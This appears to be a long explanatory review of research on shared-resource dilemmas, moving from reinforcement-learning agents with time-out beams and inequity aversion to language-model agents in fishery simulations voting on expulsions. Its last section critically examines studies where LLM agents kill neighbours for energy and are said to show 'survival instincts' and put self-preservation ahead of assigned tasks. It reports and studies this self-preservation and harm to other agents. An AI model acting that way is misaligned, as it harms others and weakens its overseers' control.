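Earnings were more unequal on the maps where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn to hold a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead faded where the regions were equally good, presumably because other agents learned to hold regions of their own, but the other agents never caught up where one region was richer.

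The map with equal regions still had only four regions for twelve agents. If four agents each held one region and took equal shares of the harvest, while the other eight got nothing, the equality measure would be only a third. Inequality can therefore last without an unusually good region, and the followed agent's lead can fade while most of the group remains shut out.

### When everyone does best by attacking

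With twelve agents, a payoff table would be far too large to read, so Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It reduces the game to two options, such as attacking and not attacking, and plots what an agent earns from each against the number of other agents who choose one of them. The table below presents such a diagram for four agents, with invented payoffs.

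| Agents that do not attack | Each attacker earns | Each non-attacker earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 42 | 54 |
| 4 | – | 40 | 40 |

Each of the four agents earns more by attacking, however many of the other three attack. Attacking earns it 50 if all the others attack and 90 if none do, compared with 40 in either case for not attacking. All four therefore attack and earn 50 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, but they would average 60 if two of them stopped.

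The researchers' diagram after 3,000 episodes of training shows the same pattern. Attacking was each agent's best choice whatever the others did, so all twelve attack in equilibrium. Yet the average return was highest when only five of the twelve attacked. One NIPS reviewer thought the peak was at six, which would not change the conclusion.

The effect of adding a non-attacker changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-attacker lowered everyone's return. After 3,000 episodes, when there were already more than five non-attackers, adding another raised the attackers' returns and lowered those of the other non-attackers. Attackers had fewer beams to avoid, while the other non-attackers had another competitor that they could not keep away.

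The non-attackers did not fire, but they could still take the last apple in a patch. The diagram therefore compares groups with more and less fighting, and does not include a group whose members all leave enough apples for the patch to regrow. The peak at seven non-attackers is therefore not evidence that a commons needs five attackers.

### What "solved" means here

Perolat and colleagues write that the agents "solved" (their quotation marks) the tragedy of the commons by reducing their effective population. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who later rebuilt the game for a project on cooperation, call the real-world implications alarming but concede that the original researchers aimed to describe behaviour, not recommend it.

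The gain in efficiency is real in the sense that the group as a whole collected more than it had at the low point. The measure counts all twelve agents, including those serving a time-out, so the apples they miss lower the total. But a time-out does no lasting harm, because the agent returns after 25 steps as able to harvest as before, and no agent drops out if it eats too little. If someone sinks a fisher's boat, he cannot expect to be back at work after a fortieth of the season, and the loss may push him below the survival threshold.

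If the recovery happens because fewer agents are in the field, the agents could have achieved it by taking turns, without wasting time on chasing. In the example with 120 hits, nine of the twelve agents are in the field at any time. The number would be the same if each agent rested for a quarter of the episode. Agreeing on such a rota is hard for agents that cannot talk or bargain, as Perolat and colleagues point out, but villagers and fishers who can talk have often managed it.

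### Envy, guilt and a beam that fines

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues changed the beam so that a successful shot took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from its target, which stayed in the game. Their version of Harvest had five agents and different regrowth probabilities: 0.005 per step with one apple nearby, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more.

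Agents that care only about their own apples have little reason to pay for fines, so the researchers gave some agents a dislike of unequal scores, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people:

utility = own score − α × (average lead of the others) − β × (average lead over the others)

Both averages include all the other agents, and an agent that is not ahead (or not behind) counts as zero. The α and β terms are crude models of envy and guilt, respectively. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

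Suppose four agents, one of them envious, have 10 points each, and a fifth has 16. The envious agent's average disadvantage is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so its utility is 10 − 5 × 1.5 = 2.5. If it fines the leader, it drops to 9 points and the leader drops to −34. It is now 1 point behind each of the other three, an average disadvantage of 0.75, so its utility rises to 9 − 5 × 0.75 = 5.25 even though it lost a point. In the game, agents collected apples at different steps, so they compared running totals that gave older rewards less weight.

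A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. Timing mattered because an agent that overharvests pulls ahead immediately and can be fined immediately. Delaying the envy signal removed the benefit. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

The agents collected many more apples but lost a large part of their points to fines, much as students in the 1992 laboratory game did when they could fine but not talk. The envious agent fined whoever was ahead, whether or not they had broken a rule. In Harvest the leader has often been overharvesting, so the fine usually punishes overharvesting, but an agent that got ahead by finding a rich patch and harvesting it carefully would be just as likely to be fined.

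In Gathering and the original Commons Harvest, agents had reason to attack only if it helped them collect more apples, whereas an envious agent also gains directly when a rival's score falls. The experiment therefore shows how envy can help a commons, but not that agents interested only in apples would start to punish overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram that avoids the weakness of the earlier one. They created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. They could therefore compare restrained harvesters with unrestrained ones, and the results confirmed that Harvest is a social dilemma.

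Envy did not help in the second game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a river. A fine can stop an agent from picking the last apple, but the agent does not learn from it to go and clean. Guilt worked better because an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which lets more apples grow for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the group earned much more. Most of the group has to feel guilt for this to work, since agents without it can exploit the ones that clean.

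In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), more capable agents running on language models played open-ended versions of both games, and no model fully resolved the dilemma in either. In the cleaning game, many agents cleaned at first but did less in later trials. One wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested.

Later results for inequity aversion in Harvest are also less encouraging. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, groups of inequity-averse agents improved quickly and then fell well below their peak, as ordinary agents did. Agents whose reward combined altruism and fairness learned more slowly but did not collapse. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents with a variant of inequity aversion did no better than ordinary agents, which collected 187 apples, while agents with another social preference collected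 646. This was not a direct repeat of the 2018 experiment, because the agents with the variant could not observe everyone's smoothed rewards as the 2018 agents could. They sometimes reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

### Rooms to defend in Melting Pot

Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games that tests trained agents with others they did not train with. The set includes three versions of Commons Harvest. In Open, anyone can reach any patch. In Closed, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend. In Partnership, defending a room takes two agents.

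*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded edition of the tests. Apples regrow much more slowly than in 2017, with a chance per step of 0, 0.001, 0.005 or 0.025, depending on how many apples are nearby. With only one nearby, an apple takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow, so agents that nearly strip a patch have almost lost it.

In one test of the Open version, five trained agents share the field with two strangers that never fire their beams but harvest too much. The designers expect the five to limit their own harvest and fire at the strangers when the strangers come too close to a patch. This resembles a sanction because the targets overharvest, but the strangers never agreed to a limit, and a hit also keeps them from the apples. A lobsterman who loses his traps to a harbour gang is similarly both punished and kept from the catch.

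In the Partnership version, two agents start in a room with two entrances, and anyone they hit reappears outside. Each has to guard one entrance and trust the other not to strip the apples they share. The designers trained some of the unfamiliar agents used in testing to be good partners by penalising them heavily for crossing the middle of the room. A tested agent paired with such a partner does well if it guards its own side and harvests sustainably.

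Melting Pot scores a group by the average return of the agents under test, so the score doesn't depend on how they share the apples. Two owners with 100 apples each and three outsiders with none score 40, the same as five agents with 40 each. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this and note that agents could in principle take turns and collect just as much with less inequality, but they have never seen agents learn to do so.

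Agents trained on the group's average return did best in the Open and Partnership versions, but across the whole suite they did worse than agents trained on their own returns. An agent that shares in the group's return has less reason to race for the last apple, but it has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped.

### Repeating the experiment

Attempts to reproduce the 2017 result have had mixed success. Dougherty and colleagues built their own version with ten agents and the same 25-step removal. The beam raised total reward, as expected from the original account, but lowered sustainability. Both can happen because sustainability is measured by the average time at which apples are collected. A group that collects 100 apples evenly over the first 500 steps has an average collection time of 250, compared with 500 for a group that collects 80 evenly over 1,000 steps. Still, the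 result conflicts with the claim that fighting preserved the stock. Dougherty and colleagues describe one trial of each version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A public reputation score was meant to lead agents to use the beam against overharvesters. An agent lost reputation by taking isolated apples or hitting others, and gained it by passing apples without taking them. Attacks fell slightly, but rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed. The agents apparently did not learn to treat a rival with a bad reputation differently.

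Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with a form of Q-learning, though in a single run. Agents trained with PPO, a newer and now more common method, collapsed and never recovered, even with much longer training. PPO learns only from recent play, while Q-learning keeps a store of older experience. The researchers suggest that once every agent overharvests, PPO has no examples of anything better to learn from. If so, recovery depends on the learning method as well as on the beam, and agents trained with other methods may not recover.

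Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the beam, which researchers have changed from one version to the next.

| Version | What a hit does to the target | What firing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Removes it for 25 steps | Time |
| Dougherty and colleagues | Removes it for 25 steps | Time |
| Hughes and colleagues | Takes 50 points but leaves it in play | 1 point for each hit |
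| Partnership version in Melting Pot | Removes it, and it returns outside the room | Time |
| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | Moves it to a random starting place | Time |

The last version comes from *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026). In this version, a hit can drive a rival off a patch, but it does not keep the rival out of play while the apples regrow. Depletion still worsened early in training and then eased, until the agents kept apples on the board to the end of the game. Recovery is therefore possible without time-outs, at least under a training method designed to produce fair outcomes.

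Demir and colleagues gave five of their ten Harvest agents a wider beam than the others. They counted an agent as defecting if it took the last apples or hit an agent that was not defecting, but not if it hit a defector. The 2017 measures, including the one for peace, do not distinguish between these two kinds of hit.

Caftory and colleagues got PPO agents out of the collapse by changing the agents' rewards. They scored whole episodes on a measure such as efficiency and trained a network, called a reward model, to predict higher rewards for the kind of play found in the better episodes. Five agents then learned from these predictions instead of from the apples they ate. One version of the model gave less reward for eating an apple with no others around it, although nobody had programmed that rule.

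When the researchers scored episodes on both efficiency and peace, the agents became more peaceful without collecting fewer apples, so a good harvest in this field did not require fighting. But these agents no longer pursued their own scores. The researchers had chosen the goal and used the same reward model for all five agents.

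## Language models sharing a fishery, from over-harvesting to votes on expulsion

The agents in Commons Harvest could not speak, and they learned to use their beams over thousands of episodes. Language-model agents can talk and write rules from the start, so they can try the remedies that worked in Törbel and in the laboratory. Agents in the first well-known fishing simulation of this kind could only discuss how much to take, but in a version from September 2026 they can also write binding laws and vote a member out.

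### Five agents and a lake that refills

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the early simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, all copies of one language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents learn what each of them caught and discuss it before the next month. A run lasts twelve months, but the fishery collapses for good if fewer than 5 tons remain. The prompt tells each agent to maximize its long-run income and does not ask it to cooperate.

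Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double. If each agent takes 10 tons in the first month, 50 remain and the lake refills to 100. They can repeat this all year and catch 120 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and the lake recovers only to 80. Taking 12 each again leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. They empty the lake, having caught 32 tons each.

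One greedy agent does less damage. If it takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake recovers to 80, and the group can restore it to 100 by taking 6 each the next month. The greedy agent gains 10 tons and then gives up 4, while each of the others loses 4.

Most models of the time failed badly. Piatti and colleagues also ran the game as a shared pasture and a polluted river, with the same arithmetic. Across the three versions, the best model tested, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did so, and most of those emptied the lake in the first month.

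The over-harvesting may have come more from poor arithmetic than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models how much to take without any group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on such questions also kept their fisheries going for longer. In another test, the researchers told each agent how much everyone could catch before the lake began to shrink, and the resource lasted about four months longer on average. They meant this to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the result of the calculation, so it's unclear whether the moral prompt or the arithmetic helped.

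Talking also helped. Agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not communicate. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents played the first three months by themselves. The researchers then added a fifth, whose only goal was its own profit and which had not seen the earlier discussions. Only 33 per cent of these runs lasted, compared with 53 per cent in the ordinary game. In some runs the other four persuaded the newcomer to take less, but persuasion was their only defence, because they could not fine it or keep it off the lake.

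### Newer models under pressure

Several models have since done much better in a similar game for four equal users. Borah (2026) reports in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and two smaller models kept a shared pool going for twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40 per cent of runs. However, the game is more forgiving than GovSim. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar the group leaves in the pool, so taking $3 gains it only a quarter of a point overall.

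Borah then gave one of the four agents, the "king", more power. The king chooses last, sees what the three "peasants" have taken, and may take everything that remains. If the peasants take $15 each from a full pool of $120, $75 remains. The king can then take $15, which earns it 20 points and lets the pool refill, or take all $75, which earns it 25 points once and nothing afterwards. A sensible king therefore waits until the last round to empty the pool.

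In the runs that lasted, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 did roughly this. Most others did not wait; GPT-4o-mini, for example, took 96 per cent of the remainder and ended the game in the first round. GPT-5 lasted twelve rounds in every run among equals but in none with a king. Across the six models, the share of runs that lasted fell from 90 per cent among equals to 23 per cent with a king. The king's power to take other users' shares ruined the king too, and the peasants could not remove that power.

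A shortage can have a similar effect among equals. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents that cannot communicate draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrows like a fish stock. Each must keep its own supply going. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round beyond what they generate themselves. The researchers held that need fixed and varied how fast the reserve regrew.

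Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replace 11 kWh or more. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, though they could have avoided this by switching off some equipment or sharing more of their own surplus. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would save the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents' failure therefore looks more like short-sightedness than selfishness, though the calculation considered only users who never change their strategy.

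In a large group, a member that over-harvests bears much less of the damage it causes than in a small one, which is the problem with Hardin's herdsmen. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three recent models to write strategies for a shared resource and turn them into programs, which then played in groups of up to 256. A program either holds back or takes twice as much. At full stock, one program that takes the larger amount reduces the next round's stock by about 16 per cent in a group of four, but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64.

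The researchers then simulated users who copy whichever models and instructions earn more. In groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up telling their programs to serve the group, and the groups achieved 91 per cent of the possible gain. In groups of 64, the figures were 19 per cent and 15 per cent. The programs saw only how many others had held back in the previous round, so they could not identify or expel an offender.

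### Laws that can remove a member

GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), adds that power. Gregory Rehm of Meta keeps the lake and its five fishers but gives each fisher a survival threshold of 7 fish a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

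After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, take back part of an excessive catch, move savings between members, spend from a common treasury, or remove someone from the group. The software tries each proposal on a copy of the game. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would remove. If a majority approves, the law runs again in every later round until the agents repeal it.

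Rehm compared three lakes that differ in whether they can supply five agents, who together need 35 fish a round. In the first, capacity stays at 100 and the sustainable yield is 50. In the second, capacity falls to 65 and the yield to 32.5, so the good early rounds only just make up for the later deficit. In the third, which Rehm calls fatal, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, enough for exactly four agents.

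Eight models each played every version five times, which gives 40 runs per version. Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that last all twelve rounds without anybody starving.

| Lake | Sustainable yield in the end | Need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is weak. The gain is nine runs out of 40, which is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. Four of those nine runs came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which ruined even the rich lake within about three rounds when it had no laws. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without. Mistral Large 3 failed every time in both versions because its groups caught too little. They almost never overfished,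 but members starved beside a healthy lake.

In fatal scarcity, one of 40 runs succeeded. Rehm then changed one feature of the game at a time. In one version, the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting. In another, one agent could enact laws without a vote. In a third, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law.

| Version of fatal scarcity | Runs in which nobody starved | Runs that lasted twelve rounds | Average number of members left in those that lasted |
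|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 of 40 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 10 | 1.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 15 | 2.2 |
| One dictator | 6 of 40 (15%) | 11 | 1.7 |
| Stocked treasury | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 13 | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury had the same success rate, but all eleven successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five. The lake falls short by 7 fish a round, so the treasury's 100 units can cover the deficit for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasts. Proposals to expel someone also fell from 23 per cent of all bills to 6 per cent once the group could feed everyone.

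### Many proposals and few expulsions

Agents proposed expulsion more often when fish were short. Under ordinary majority voting, 14 per cent of bills in the rich lake could remove a member, compared with 29 per cent in the lake with no slack and 23 per cent in the lake with fatal scarcity. These bills rarely passed. Under fatal scarcity, the agents passed 5 of 147, compared with about a third of the bills that only limited catches.

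The contents of the bills make it less clear that groups failed, as Rehm concludes, because voters rejected the laws that would have saved them. In fatal scarcity, 118 bills named the people they would remove at once, and 91 of these would have removed two or more. The lake could support four, so a voter had good reason to reject most of the 118. Self-interest also played a part. Agents that a bill would remove voted for it 6 per cent of the time, but even those it would spare did so only 18 per cent of the time.

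The dictator version also suggests that the vote was only part of the problem. Every expulsion bill took effect under a dictator, yet only 15 per cent of runs succeeded, a gain over majority voting that could be due to chance. But the dictators enacted only about three laws per run, compared with almost eleven in the groups that reasoned at length, so their results may reflect too few laws rather than bad ones.

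Extended reasoning raised the share of expulsion bills that passed from 3 to 30 per cent. Most of that increase came from two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which had proposed no expulsions without reasoning. Reasoning also cut the average survival of Qwen 3.5 Flash groups from more than ten rounds to fewer than three.

Early expulsions had better results than late ones. All seven runs with a removal in the first three rounds avoided starvation, but only one in six did when the first removal came in the seventh round or later. An early removal leaves more time for the lower demand to help, but groups that acted early may also have been better at managing the lake, so Rehm treats the pattern as only suggestive.

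### The same law with and without a name

To find out why voters rejected expulsions, Rehm took one law from an actual run and put several versions of it to a vote. When the stock falls to a set level, the law limits catches and removes any member whose last catch and savings total less than 7. In the ballots, one agent had caught 5 and the rest 7, so the law would remove only that agent.

A single number in the law determines whether it expels an agent immediately or only if the stock later falls to 10. The preview of the immediate version shows which agent will be expelled, while the preview of the deferred version shows no effects because nothing happens yet. The eight models approved the immediate version 8 per cent of the time and the deferred version 55 per cent.

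In the deferred version, two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most had noticed it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, approval fell for both versions but remained much higher for the deferred one, at 35 per cent against 4 per cent for the other.

These two versions differ both in timing and in whether they name anyone. A follow-up experiment separated the two.

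| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal if the stock later falls to 10 | 33% | 55% |

Timing affected the votes more than naming did. Naming the agent to be removed mainly changed that agent's own vote. In the deferred version, it cut agents' approval of their own removal from 54 to 15 per cent, but their approval of another agent's removal only from 56 to 51 per cent.

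Rehm presents the gap as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than the models' ethics. But the deferred law also removes nobody unless the stock collapses, so a voter can consistently oppose expelling someone today and accept expulsion as a last resort. In the live games, agents enacted 66 laws that could remove members but named nobody at the time of the vote. Only 24 of these laws were in runs that later removed anyone.

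The voters preferred the deferred version, which was the least likely to harm anyone. It was also the least able to save them, because it would have come too late to do much good. If 10 fish remain and a single agent takes the 7 it needs, the other 3 double to 6, which is too few for even one agent. Without savings, nobody could survive, however many members the group expelled.

It can still be sensible to agree on a rule before anyone knows who will lose by it, as drawing straws was for the five fishers who could not all reach the survival threshold. A deferred expulsion is somewhat similar, although anyone who read Rehm's ballot carefully could see which agent was currently short of fish.

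### Voting on one's own removal

The agents wrote 98 per cent of their expulsion bills without naming anyone in the program. A preview then showed whom each rule would expel, which sometimes included the agent that wrote it. In fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, an agent voted for its own bill 66 per cent of the time when the preview listed only others, but 19 per cent of the time when the list included the agent itself. Extended reasoning raised these figures to 94 and 39 per cent, leaving a gap of about the same size.

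A separate experiment tested how much the wording of the prompt could change this. Rehm wrote a simple law that would permanently remove one named agent, and asked each model to vote on it as a member of the group. Models approved their own removal 4 per cent of the time in plenty, 8 per cent with no slack and 34 per cent in fatal scarcity. In fatal scarcity, the lake could supply at most 364 fish over twelve rounds, which was enough for four members, who needed 336, but not for five, who needed 420.

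Rehm then added short notes to the start of the prompt. A note about duty to the community raised models' approval of their own removal in fatal scarcity to 91 per cent, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note hardly changed votes on removing somebody else, but the self-interest note made models more willing to vote for it.

Each note was a short paragraph that came close to telling the model how to vote, though Rehm describes the difference as the effect of a single sentence. The duty note said that supporting hard rules that make a member leave was a virtue, and that the group's survival would reward self-sacrifice. The self-interest note told the model to distrust laws that would remove it. Rehm concedes that the duty note sets an upper limit on what framing can do. The result is good evidence that models follow such instructions even when this hurts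 them in the game, and weaker evidence that a passing phrase would sway them.

Another note said that the group could remove a member only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. With this note, approval of removing someone else fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a note saying that the removed agent would not survive long. Rehm infers that procedural requirements deter the models more than a peer's death does. But the proposed law met none of the three conditions, so a model that voted no may just have been following the note's rule.

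*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GovSim's fishery with extra text about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced each other. Groups of three usually managed the lake better when the text described good relations than when it described bad ones. Compared with adding no text, describing good relations helped some models and hurt others. Even a statement that all relations were neutral changed the results.

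### Whether the group had to expel anyone, and whom

Rehm's main measure makes expulsion look more useful than it was. A run counts as a success if four members are expelled and the last one keeps fishing alone, but as a failure if one member starves and the other four survive. If each of the 40 groups in fatal scarcity had expelled one member early and fished carefully, 160 agents would have remained. In the actual runs, 18 remained under ordinary voting, 33 with extended reasoning, and 56 when the group had a treasury.

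In the only success under ordinary voting, a law passed halfway through the game, when the stock was already low, removed four of the five agents, including its author. The vote was three to two, and all three votes in favor came from agents the law removed. The remaining agent then had the lake to itself, though earlier restraint could have kept four members fed.

In theory, the group might not have had to expel anyone. The lake starts at 100 and shrinks to 56 over three rounds. If the agents always leave just enough fish to refill it and then empty it in the last round, they can catch a total of about 430 fish, slightly more than the 420 that five members need. They would have to save almost all of the early surplus for the later rounds, with almost no room for error. With the treasury, they had that reserve without having to plan so far ahead.

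The criteria for expulsion were often poor. The notes in the program that removed four members described a fair lottery, but the program kept whoever had been in the game for the shortest time. Since all five had started together, it kept the first name on the list. A law by Qwen 3.5 Flash explicitly removed agents by their position on the list. The law in the replayed ballot expelled whoever had too little to live on, so the members who had suffered most from the shortage would be expelled first.

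A majority that expels a minority takes the minority's share of the fish, even if the procedure is orderly. The expelled members need not have broken any rule, so the expulsion is not a sanction like the fines in Törbel. It also differs somewhat from a harbour gang turning away a stranger, because the expelled members belonged to the group and could vote on the law.

The prompt also introduced the idea of expulsion. Whenever the agents could propose a law, they read a list of what laws could change, including whether a member was in or out of the game and how many members the group could have. That may explain why they proposed expulsions even in the rich lake, where 50 fish a round were more than enough for everyone, but not why they proposed more when fish were short, since the list was the same in all three lakes. Scarcity probably made expulsion more attractive to them, though groups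 without such a list might have thought of it less often, or might have thought of rationing first.

Rehm's results are also hard to generalise to any particular model, because each model played only five times in each condition, so a single run changes its success rate by 20 percentage points. Four of the dictators' six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B, and three models produced all eleven successes with the treasury. One of those three, Qwen 3.5 Flash, kept all five members alive in every run with the treasury and failed in every run with extended reasoning.

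## Language models that can attack one another for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let each agent kill a neighbour and take its energy, without the vote that agents in Rehm's fishery usually needed to remove one another. Their agents ran on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded by newer ones. These agents could attack on their first move, without the long training that the learning agents in Gathering needed before they attacked.

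### A grid with food and killing

The design follows Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs gather sugar on a grid. Here the grid measures 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce offspring. It gains 50 units when it steps onto a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Each agent sees only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it and keeps notes from its last three steps. It can send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or attack the neighbour, which kills it and transfers its energy to the attacker.

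The prompt gives the agents no goal, not even survival, but it states that they die without energy and can "attack and kill other agents" to get more. At every step, each agent fills in a form with its thoughts and feelings, its next move and, optionally, the number of an agent to attack.

In a run with plentiful food and with attacking and sharing switched off, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In a longer run, the researchers allowed attacking and sharing but capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, so some killing happened while food remained on the grid.

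### Two agents and nothing to eat

In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift.

| Model | Attack | Gift | Attack in a "game" | Gift in a "game" |
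|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each entry. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches two gifts in one trial and none in the other five.

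GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in one of six when the prompt mentioned a game. This is weak evidence that mentioning a game matters. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a fall that large about 4 times in 100, and this was the largest change among eight models. The results with no attacks are also weak evidence, because a model that attacks a quarter of the time would make no attacks in six trials 18 per cent of the time.

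The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures contradict this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the ordinary prompt.

### What an attacker could gain

If both agents stand still, each lasts about 20 steps. An agent that immediately kills the other has 40 units of energy and lasts about 40 steps, but then it starves too. If it waits until both are down to 5 units, killing the other gives it only 5 more steps. Giving energy away doesn't increase the pair's combined survival time either, because it shortens one agent's life by as much as it lengthens the other's.

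But the agents did not know this. Their standard prompt stated that the grid had energy sources, and they could see only two squares in any direction. An agent with 20 units of energy could make ten moves in a straight line and see 75 of the 900 squares. With its neighbour's energy as well, it could make twenty moves and see 125. If the grid had held a single energy source, placed at random, killing the neighbour would have raised the agent's chance of finding it from about 8 per cent to 14 per cent.

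Two agents that walked in opposite directions would see 130 squares in total, so they could search just as well without one killing the other. But the agent that found the food would have to come back and share it, with little energy left for the trip. In many trials the agents searched together, and both starved.

An attack was therefore useful according to what the agents had been told, though it could not save anyone in their actual world. This makes GPT-4o's behaviour less strange, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1, which had the same information, never attacked.

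### Instinct, imitation or invitation

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and call the result evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They think GPT-4o attacked less in the game version because it took the ordinary version as a real threat. But a model that imitates stories could behave the same way, since a story about two starving strangers would probably end differently from one about a friendly game. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." A character in such a story might say the same, so the message doesn't show whether the model would protect itself in other settings.

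Another experiment suggests that a model that kills for energy may still give up its life when told to. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned them that the path led through poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half the starvation trials. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of the trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. Turning back may have been sensible, because the poison probably killed the three obedient models before they reached the treasure. They advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path.

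In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents in the 2025 study had put self-preservation, including attacks on competitors, ahead of assigned tasks. This combines two separate experiments, because the agents that attacked had no assigned task. In the new project, six agents work online on a monthly budget and count as dead if they spend it all. The researchers removed a clause against self-preservation from the software they built on, so the agents' efforts to keep going are weak evidence that they already had a drive to survive.

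The agents may have attacked because attacking was on their list of actions. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they replaced "kill" with "eliminate" or "attack", so the word "kill" was probably not responsible. But they always offered agents the attack and a reward for it. They could have tested whether listing the attack prompted agents to use it by making it yield no energy. If agents still killed as often, they would not be doing it for energy.

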